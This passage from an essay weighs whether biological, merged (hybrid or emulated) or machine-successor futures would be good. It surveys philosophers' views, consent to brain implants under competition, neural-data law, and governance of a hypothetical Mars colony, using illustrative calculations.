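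Harmful lock-in and lasting protection use the same methods, so they must differ in what the rules forbid and who can revise them. A permanent ban on enslaving digital minds leaves those minds free to disagree about almost everything else, whereas a permanent official religion settles in advance most of the questions they might want to ask. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The opposite extreme is what Ord calls an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says could be as bad as extinction or worse.

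Protecting rights permanently has its own dangers. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this could also lock in its own values. The people who choose which rights to protect could also choose wrongly. If the American founders had been able to enforce their original constitution forever, it would still require the return of escaped slaves. The founders of a merged civilisation might make a similar mistake about kinds of minds they had never met.

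## Whether a merged future would be good

Before founders make any values permanent, they need to decide what sort of future is worth having. There are three main candidates. In a biological future, people stay as they are and use very good tools. Medicine keeps them healthy, AI does most of the work, and robots explore the galaxy for them. In a merged future, people's descendants are hybrids or emulations in which human minds continue. In a successor future, machines have replaced people, and no human minds continue in them.

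The line between the biological and merged futures is blurry. In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) reports the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's view that people have already crossed it by coming to depend on computers. But these people still have human minds, bodies and children, and the moral disagreement is mostly about what happens when those change.

### Heirs to be proud of

Moravec sees intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that they will grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we can view them as "children of our minds". Parents usually hope their children will outdo them, and he expects people to feel the same about machines. In the Nautilus extract, Lovelock also called humans the parents of the electronic beings, and thought people should feel proud as well as sad that nearly four billion years of biological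 life were ending.

Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue in the universe after we die. Some people who build AI talk in similar terms. Spinney (2026) describes in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about reproducing biologically.

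In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagines humans, former humans and machines existing side by side, and he does not want people driven out to make room for their successors. People on Earth live on a pension funded by taxes on robot companies, and the age at which it starts gradually falls towards birth. They also have the vote, which robots do not. Anyone who wants to become a machine of unlimited power must give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. There, these "ex-humans" mix with machines that companies have abandoned, and as the two groups trade designs, their different origins become hard to see.

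But parents' pride in their children depends on what the children are like, and Moravec's machines may not stay as he describes them. He expects ex-humans to remain decent because immortals with long memories will refuse to deal with cheats. Yet he also writes that beings who fall behind their neighbours in space are "likely to be eaten", and that this may be the usual fate of people who stay too long on Earth before leaving. Selection would keep changing the survivors' basic principles, and after a million years they might retain few of the goals and values that made them seem like our children.

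Having created conscious machines would also not be a reason for humans to disappear. According to MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people who created conscious robots would owe them more than they owe human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children. But parents' duty to look after a child doesn't require them to die so that the child can inherit their property.

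### Dignity without human ancestry

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) defends the possibility of beings with indefinitely long healthy lives, much greater intelligence than any human, and perhaps new senses. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, which some people have much more of than others. He argues that posthumans could have both, because dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its ancestry. A hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman, yet we haven't lost our dignity by learning to read and living in cities.

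The bioethicist Leon Kass, a critic of enhancement, fears that mastering our own nature would turn us into contented cows, like the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom answers that Huxley's citizens are less capable than we are, because their rulers stunted them on purpose. Fukuyama worries that if higher beings existed, infants or disabled people might lose some of their moral status. Bostrom replies that moral status isn't a fixed quantity. Western societies have extended it to women, non-white people and men without property, and could extend it again without taking it from anyone.

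Bostrom is less convincing about the danger of violence. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could gang up on the shortest 10 per cent but do not. However, tall people do not think a thousand times faster than short people, and they have short friends, relatives and customers. He does treat a being that could take over the planet as a special case, and says its creator would have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

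Bostrom's argument shows that merged people could live worthy lives, but not that they would. It also gives no reason to prefer a merger to succession by machines. If ancestry is irrelevant, a machine with no human past could have as much dignity as an emulated person. He recommends letting individuals decide which enhancements to use, so he would accept a future in which some people merged and others didn't.

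### What might not survive enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities close to what is possible for humans now, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. According to Bronstein's (2010) *Book review*, Agar argues in *Humanity's End* that human art, relationships and morality are valuable from a human point of view, and that we have no evidence that posthumans would share any of our values. Bronstein finds this plausible, noting that few humans share other apes' great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

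Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It had 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player whose brain chip gave them the same abilities could compete with Deep Blue but would miss the experience of developing a talent over many years. If everyone had the chip, Agar thinks, chess would lose its point. A critical review replies that if our descendants were too clever to enjoy our problems, they could presumably find harder ones.

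Agar also compares radical enhancement to the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose love and ambition. They think life is much better now, so they try to convert everyone else. If the comparison holds, merged people's enthusiasm for merging would be weak evidence that they had gained from it. The reviewer objects that segregationists in the American South also saw racial integration as a threat to their basic values. So people's horror at a change before it happens can be just as misleading as their approval afterwards.

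Agar replies to the charge that he is prejudiced against posthumans by arguing that racism and sexism harm people who exist, whereas no posthumans exist yet. This defends a decision not to create posthumans, but it would no longer apply once they existed. He also worries that radically enhanced beings would have a higher moral status than humans, so a rescuer at a fire might have to save one of them before a human, as we would save a human before a cat. But beings with better moral judgement might conclude that we had undervalued cats, and treat both cats and humans better than we treat animals now.

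### Is merger extinction by another name?

Torres thinks that a merger would bring about the extinction it is supposed to prevent. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres accuses Altman of telling people that they can avoid extinction only by going extinct. The argument has four premises:

1. Merged people would not belong to the species *Homo sapiens*.
2. If merger became the norm, no members of *Homo sapiens* would eventually remain.
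3. Once no members of *Homo sapiens* remain, humanity has been destroyed.
4. The destruction of humanity would be terrible.

The first premise is plausible for uploads, which Torres expects to have no physical bodies, never age, and share memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals break down. It is much less plausible for hybrids. Agar defines a species as a group whose members can normally reproduce with one another and want to, and a woman with a brain implant can still have children with a man without one.

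The second premise is a forecast. Torres argues in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that many advocates of a posthuman future don't want *Homo sapiens* to die out but care little whether it survives. Torres expects the species to die out anyway, because biological people would use resources that posthumans believed they could use better. That could happen if competition continued, but a society might also protect its biological members permanently.

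The third premise depends on what "humanity" means. The Truthdig essay calls the disappearance of our species "terminal" extinction, and its disappearance without any successors "final" extinction. Someone who promises to prevent human extinction may mean only the final kind. Bostrom, for instance, later defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. This definition is too broad for most purposes. As Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, an AI could kill everyone and humanity would still exist, because the AI itself would count as humanity.

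Defining humanity as a species has problems too. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but art, science and complex language would not, and many people would say that humanity was over. She also imagines our species evolving into a different human species, and presumes that most scholars of extinction would see nothing particularly bad in this. So the survival of the species may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the survival of humanity.

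Finneron-Burns still agrees with Torres about uploads. She thinks humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if uploads replaced people. She draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Which species writes music may not matter from the universe's point of view, but we feel a kinship with our own kind, and that is a real reason to want humans to continue. However, if a woman's husband uploaded and still had his old temper and told the same jokes, she might feel more kinship with him than with a biological stranger.

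Humanity could end without anyone destroying it, just as a girl's childhood ends when she grows up, though nobody has destroyed her. So if no biological humans remained, it would not necessarily follow that humanity had been destroyed. That inference is much stronger if uploading kills the person, as the animal account of identity implies.

### The same population by two routes

In Torres's ethical theory, how the change happens matters a great deal. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On a "further-loss view", it is also bad because the world loses such things as future happiness, art or science. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications and some sympathy for the further-loss view. On a strict equivalence view,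 a merger that hurt nobody and cut no life short would not be bad, even if it left no members of *Homo sapiens*. Torres's case against merger is therefore strongest where people would be forced into it, shut out of it or killed.

Two histories could end with the same population. In the first, people choose implants, then artificial brain parts, and finally emulation. The change takes about 1,000 years, everyone who prefers to stay biological lives out a full life, and the result is ten billion merged minds. In the second, a government kills ten billion people in a single year and starts up ten billion minds identical to those in the first history, including their memories of a peaceful transition.

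Whether a population is good is a separate question from whether it came about rightly. A visitor who met only the final populations could not tell the histories apart, and might judge the two societies equally happy. But if the murdered people had an average of 40 years left, they lost 400 billion years of life in total, as well as any say in what replaced them. Their killers also wronged them, however well the new minds lived.

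A gradual change can still go badly. People may agree to each step under pressure, and small losses can add up. If each generation kept 95 per cent of what the previous one valued, only about 13 per cent would remain after 40 generations. Whether this would be a tragedy depends on what replaced the lost values. People today have probably lost much of what hunter-gatherers valued, but few want to live as they did.

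### Counting conscious lives

Some philosophers think only the quality and number of conscious lives matter. On the total view, one future is better than another if and only if it contains more total value, which utilitarians measure as well-being. The number of future lives could be enormous. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and 100-year lives. Supporters of digital life have estimated that the Milky Way alone could hold 10^45 digital people per century, running on planet-sized computers.

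By these numbers, biological bodies look very wasteful. Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that we should provide a significantly better world for future generations if we can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He concludes that if we could create artificial beings with any traits we chose, we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources could go to beings with better lives.

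Many people would not consider the end of their families and cultures a small loss. Shiller's reasoning would also apply to the artificial beings, who would have to be replaced in turn as soon as they could build something happier. Another objection is that we can value a thing without wanting as much of it as possible. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. People who want a forest to last have to replace the trees that die, but they don't have to plant more forests.

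The positions differ in how they compare a merger with succession:

| Position | Preferred future | Merged descendants or machine successors? |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Machine heirs in space, with biological humans retired on Earth | Both are heirs, and their origins will blur |
| Bostrom | Whatever mixture individuals freely choose | Either could have full dignity |
| Agar | Biological, with moderate enhancement | Neither can be relied on to keep what humans value |
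| Torres | Biological | Either would end the species if it replaced everyone |
| Finneron-Burns | Biological, with reason, culture and flourishing | Neither is better than extinction if no humans remain |
| Shiller | Whichever contains the best lives, probably artificial | Human ancestry gives no advantage |

None of them clearly prefers merged descendants to both alternatives. People who welcome merged descendants have little reason to reject machine successors, and those who reject machine successors mostly reject complete merger too. Someone who ranks merger first needs a further reason, such as wanting particular people to survive, perhaps themselves or their children, or doubting that machines with no human origin would be conscious.

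### If the minds feel nothing

If only conscious lives count, a galaxy of intelligent machines that felt nothing would have no value, even if they wrote about joy. Doubt about whether its inhabitants would be conscious does not affect the biological future. That doubt is weaker for a hybrid with a living brain than for an emulation, and probably strongest for machine successors, because their makers need not copy anything known to be conscious.

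A simple calculation shows how doubt about consciousness might affect a decision. Suppose an ordinary human life is worth one unit, and the available resources can support 10 billion biological people per century, 100 billion emulated people or 200 billion machine successors. Suppose also that the life of an emulation or successor is worth two units if it is conscious and nothing if it isn't. The expected value of each option is the number of minds, times the value of a conscious life, times the probability of consciousness. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

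| Future | Minds per century | Value of each life if conscious | Probability of consciousness | Expected value per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 10 billion | 1 | 100% | 10 billion |
| Merged (emulations) | 100 billion | 2 | 20% | 40 billion |
| Successor | 200 billion | 2 | 5% | 20 billion |

On these assumptions, the merged future is the best choice, and it remains better than the biological one as long as emulations have more than a 5 per cent chance of being conscious. But this result depends heavily on the population figures. With 10^45 emulations per century, the merged future would be better than the biological one even if the chance of consciousness were only one in 10^35. Nobody can judge whether a probability is that small, so anyone who accepts such population figures has in effect decided the question before considering consciousness.

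The calculation also leaves out how risky the choice is. Emulations made by the same method would probably all be conscious or all not, so an expected value of 40 billion means an 80 per cent chance that none would be conscious, rather than a future in which a fifth of them are happy.

Emulations might also be conscious but miserable. If there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that conscious emulations' lives would be as bad as they would otherwise be good, the biological future has the higher expected value. The calculation also ignores how people reached each future, so it values the peaceful history and the massacre equally, apart from the years of life that the victims lost. It counts art and knowledge only as experiences, and gives no weight to anyone's wish to have human grandchildren.

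In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) applies similar reasoning to individuals, arguing that uploading is irrational because there is always some risk that it will fail. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) explains that his argument depends on uploading having a lower expected value than not uploading. This is plausible for a healthy person who can look forward to centuries of good medical care, but someone with a week to live has far less to lose. Like the healthy person, a civilisation can usually wait for better evidence, unless it is about to lose control of its AI.

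Unlike a single person, a civilisation can also move some of its members while others remain biological. In the example, keeping a tenth of the resources for biological people would leave room for one billion of them and 90 billion emulations. The expected value would fall only from 40 billion to 37 billion, and at least a billion conscious people would live in every century. They could continue investigating whether the emulations felt anything.

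## Who would choose, and whether the choice could be undone

A civilisation that uploads some of its members and leaves the rest biological needs a way to decide who is uploaded. The obvious way is to let people choose for themselves. That works only if people can realistically refuse, and it works much better if those who upload first can reverse their decision.

### Consent under competition

In his April 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, the investor D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people would refuse brain chips at first and accept them later. In his scenario, a colleague gets one, and the others hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said (quoted in Center for Genetics and Society, 2026). According to Recall's summary (2026), he also argued that AI will replace people if it stays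 separate from them, and that humanity must share the future together or not at all.

Schneider called the idea that people must merge with AI to survive "very twisted", as SoylentNews (2026) reports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that writers almost always present the push to move beyond the human as inevitable. If merger were inevitable, there would be little point in asking people for their permission.

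Phoenix may be right that people will give in, but that would not show that the chip had made them better off. Suppose the price and surgical risk of a chip leave its owner 3 points worse off, but the chip wins her 10 points' worth of work from people without one. The first buyer gains 7 points. Once everyone else has a chip, anyone still holding out is down 10 points and would lose only 3 by getting one. When everyone has a chip, the advantages cancel and each person is 3 points worse off than if nobody had one. If the chip also raised each person's real output by 5 points, people would still all get it, but they would end up 2 points better off.

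People can still choose freely under this kind of pressure. A taxi driver who buys a navigation system because her customers expect it has chosen freely enough, since she could do other work and can switch it off. It is harder to call a choice free when someone must have brain surgery or lose their livelihood. A father who gets an implant because every employer in town wants one has consented, but out of need.

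Consent also becomes harder to interpret once a device can write to the brain. Huxiu's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) describes how the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste's team trained mice to drink when stripes on a screen moved up and down and to stop when they moved sideways. The team recorded which neurons responded, then switched off the screen and activated the same neurons with lasers. The mice licked as often, for as long and after the same delay as they had for real stripes. Nobody can do this to a person's opinions, but if someone could, a merged person's agreement to a further step would be weak evidence of real consent.

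Society plausibly owes people who refuse implants food, housing and medical care that don't depend on having one, and courts, schools and elections that they can use without one. It does not owe them the same careers as everyone else, just as it did not owe jobs to typists who would not use computers. They also need a say in the common rules, because merged people could otherwise make refusal steadily harder. The rights that Yuste proposes for neurotechnology include fair access to enhancement. This would help poor people who want an implant, but by itself it would do nothing for people who don't want one, and they would feel more pressure the faster implants spread.

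Children cannot consent to an implant. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Parmy Olson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something similar can augment their intelligence. A child who grows up without an implant can usually still choose one at eighteen, but growing up with one cannot be undone. That favours waiting until then, unless the implant works well only in a brain that grows up with it, much as languages are easiest to learn young, in which case waiting would also close off an option.

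### How far each step can be undone

| Step | What going back would take | What would still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable device | Taking it off | Data that others have copied, and skills the owner stopped practising |
| Implant | Another operation | Whatever the device remembered or decided for its owner |
| Replaced brain tissue | New neurons, wired like the old ones | The original cells, and perhaps everything learnt since |
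| Scan that destroys the brain | A new brain and body, built to match the scan | The original brain and, on some accounts, the person |
| Society with no biological humans | Stored cells, a habitable place and someone to raise the children | Everything that only living parents pass on |

A user who throws away a brain-sensing headband does not get back the data it has already recorded. Huxiu reports that the Neurorights Foundation examined 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that all but one had unrestricted access to their users' brain data, and two-thirds could share it with third parties.

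Going back from an implant depends partly on other people. A surgeon has to be willing to remove it, and the patient needs work they can do without it. Someone who has relied on an implant for thirty years may find it harder to go back than someone who has had a little brain tissue replaced, so the order in the table is only rough.

Replacing tissue is the first step that destroys part of the brain on purpose. Moravec's patient can switch back to the original neurons only until the surgeon removes them. After that, reversing the procedure would require growing new neurons and connecting them correctly. If the artificial part had stored new memories, engineers would also have to write those memories into living cells. Each replacement is so small that there may never be an obvious moment to stop and reconsider.

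An uploaded woman who regretted the scan could not return to her old brain. Engineers might one day grow her a new body and copy her mind into it, but someone who thinks the scan killed her would regard the result as a third person. If two people fused into one mind, it would be unclear who could ask to be separated, because the fused person might be content and neither of the original two would be there to object.

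The last step affects people who never chose it. Keeping the genes would be fairly easy. A random sample of N people preserves, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/(2N) of a population's genetic diversity by the usual measure, so frozen cells from 50 people would preserve about 99 per cent, though they would miss most rare variants. Children produced from those cells would also need artificial wombs, breathable air, and machines or emulations able to raise them. Above all, somebody would have to want them, and the decision would rest with minds that had managed without biological humans for perhaps thousands of years.

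### What the existing rules cover

Most of the law so far concerns neural data. Chile was the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain data, and Colorado passed the first full neural data law in 2024, according to Huxiu. heise online's *Consumer protection* reports that California then classified neural data as sensitive personal information under its consumer privacy act. Al Jazeera's *رقاقة في الدماغ.. وادي السيليكون يخطط لامتلاك شيفرة عقلك* (2026) includes Connecticut and Montana among the states changing their privacy laws, and mentions a proposed federal MIND Act to study how to regulate such data.

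California has gone further for workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. It exempts tools that ensure safety, and tools for aircraft, space and defence work where federal law or a federal contract makes them reasonably necessary. The penalty is up to $500 per violation. National Law Review's *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But Questions Remain* noted before the signing that the bill did not define a violation, so monitoring one worker for a year might count once or many times.

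This law deals with an employer who wants to monitor employees' brains, but not with Phoenix's colleague, who buys the chip herself and works faster, or the manager who promotes her for it. It also defines neural data narrowly, as only information from measuring nervous system activity. A preserved brain has no activity, so a scan of one arguably falls outside the definition, though it might contain a person's whole memory.

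UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025, is much broader. It covers data on the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity, and even eye movements and heart rate if someone uses them to infer a mental state. It rejects explicit and implicit coercion. Under paragraph 124, workplace use must be strictly voluntary, and workers must be able to opt out at any time. Under paragraph 118, nobody should use neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children. Under paragraph 156, states should make sure their rules on enhancement do not worsen inequality or lead to discrimination.

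But the Recommendation is not binding, and *Mind over machine* (UN News, 2025) explains that governments decide how much of it to turn into law. Its right to opt out suits a headband better than the technologies further down the table, because a worker with replaced neurons could quit the job but could not remove the technology. The Recommendation applies to devices and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, and a finished emulation has no nervous system.

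The main law in space is the Outer Space Treaty, which was signed on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October. The Space Review counts 118 countries that have ratified it. Article II forbids any state to claim territory on another planet. Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and requires the appropriate state to authorise and continuously supervise private activities. Under Article VIII, a state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel. But neither this treaty nor the four later ones discusses long-term settlement on other planets, according to Pacific Standard's *Outer Space Treaties Didn’t Anticipate the Privatization of Space Travel*.

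None of these rules settles whether a destructive scan is a medical treatment or a killing, who owns a stored mind, or whether an emulation may refuse deletion. They also do not require anyone to ensure that biological humans continue to exist.

### A merger on Mars

Rees, in *Curtains For Us All?*, expects pioneers on Mars to modify themselves "out of range of any terrestrial regulation". They would be out of range of enforcement, but the law would still apply to them. The Space Review argues that Articles VI and VIII of the Outer Space Treaty keep a private settlement, its buildings and its colonists under the jurisdiction of the country that launched them. A company such as SpaceX is not a party to the treaty but, as Völkerrechtsblog points out, cannot opt out of it.

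Suppose a company takes 500 people to Mars. Thirty years later, the colony votes 400 to 100 to link its members' brains to a shared AI, and to let only linked people work on the air supply. The majority then controls the oxygen of the 100 who refused. Those people could look for another employer if they lived on Earth, but they may have to wait two years for a good date to launch from Mars.

The hundred could appeal to Washington, which would have jurisdiction over the original ships and probably over the original crew. Its claim would be weaker over a habitat built from Martian materials, or over children born there. How closely a country supervises also depends on its own law. Aoki, Jah and Hobe note in *Authorization of Space Activities* that most states claim authority over space activities on their territory and by their nationals elsewhere, but that some claim less. A colony could therefore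 look for a sponsor with laxer laws.

Even a determined government would have few ways to enforce its orders on Mars. It could stop the supply ships, but that would hurt the people it wanted to protect. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations on other planets to visitors from other member states, but only if access is reciprocal and the visitors give reasonable notice, and the trip would take about seven months. A government could also leave the treaty on one year's notice, which is less than the 26 months between good launch dates.

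Regulators have by far the most power before launch. They could require the company, as a condition of its licence, to keep return seats for everyone, put money in trust to pay for them, and maintain living quarters and jobs for people without implants. They could also forbid the enhancement of healthy children. Regulators could enforce these conditions only until the colony no longer needed imports such as chips and medicines. The return seats might be useless to people born in the colony, since nobody knows whether a body that grew up in Martian gravity could cope with Earth's.

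One argument for leaving the colonists alone is that if they all agree and the merger goes badly, the damage is limited to a few hundred people, and billions on Earth can learn from it. That argument fails if the colony starts sending probes to other stars. If the first settlers of a star system can hold it indefinitely, a vote by 400 people could determine what happens across much of the galaxy. Earth therefore has a much stronger reason to supervise launches from Mars than the colonists' use of brain implants.

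### Keeping choices open

The simplest precaution is to go slowly and keep each stage reversible for as long as possible. Suppose an implant causes dementia after 20 years, and 1,000 people get one in the first year. If the number of users doubles every year, about a billion people will have the implant when doctors discover the problem. If it doubles every five years, 16,000 will. But people who would have benefited must wait, and some will die waiting. Regulators could exempt the dying, who have little to lose from a destructive scan, but competition would tempt them to widen the exemption. A cautious country might also fall behind a less cautious one.

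A second proposal would reserve land, income and political rights for people who stay biological. Their survival would keep a return to biological life possible for the species, though not for anyone already uploaded. The reserve could become Bernal's human zoo, where people live comfortably but depend on the goodwill of their keepers. Children born there must also be free to leave, or they would be confined rather than protected. If a fifth of each generation left and the remaining couples had two surviving children each, only 11 per cent of the original number would remain after ten generations. Those couples would need an average of 2.5 surviving children to keep the population steady.

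Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would be safe from disaster and would think carefully before making irreversible decisions about its future. In space, this would mean postponing settlement beyond the solar system. A thousand-year wait would be short compared with the million years it takes to cross the galaxy at a tenth of light speed. But a single group that launched early could claim territory while everyone else was still deliberating, so someone would need the power to stop every launch. It is also unclear who would declare the reflection finished, or whether people who had edited their own values by then should take part.

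Early decisions could instead expire. A colony's charter or a claim to a star system might lapse after thirty years unless people renewed it. The main objection is MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, because rulers could use each term to secure a longer one. Requiring the approval of people outside the ruling group would help, provided the rulers had not designed those people too. The law would also have to specify whose years count, since a thirty-year term would feel like 30,000 years to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain. An expiry date also cannot restore a destroyed brain or recall a probe that has already left.

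All four proposals need enforcement, so they all face Hanson's objection that a power strong enough to enforce such rules could also lock in its own values. Forethought warns that even a worldwide commitment to a few minimal moral norms could gradually lead to a much more thorough lock-in. If a weak agreement had a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year, it would have a 95 per cent chance of failing within 300 years. A strong enforcer might reduce the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent but add a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of seizing power permanently. Over 300 years, there would then be about a 20 per cent chance that someone broke the rule first and a 40 per cent chance that the enforcer took over first. Over 30 years, those chances would be about 3 and 6 per cent. These invented rates illustrate why a strong enforcer is easier to justify for a few decades than for a few centuries.

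Countries might avoid a central enforcer. MacAskill suggests that two countries could each build police and military AI to obey a shared treaty. Each would have to inspect the internal workings of the other's systems to verify them, which would require a far better understanding of AI than researchers have now. The treaty could have an expiry date, though the two governments could agree to remove it.

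The proposals differ in how many people have to cooperate. A ban on launches fails if one capable group ignores it, so it needs a more powerful enforcer than the others. Preserving biological humans takes only one society willing to do it and able to defend itself. A country could start now, without other countries' agreement, by guaranteeing that its citizens can work, vote and see a doctor without a brain implant.
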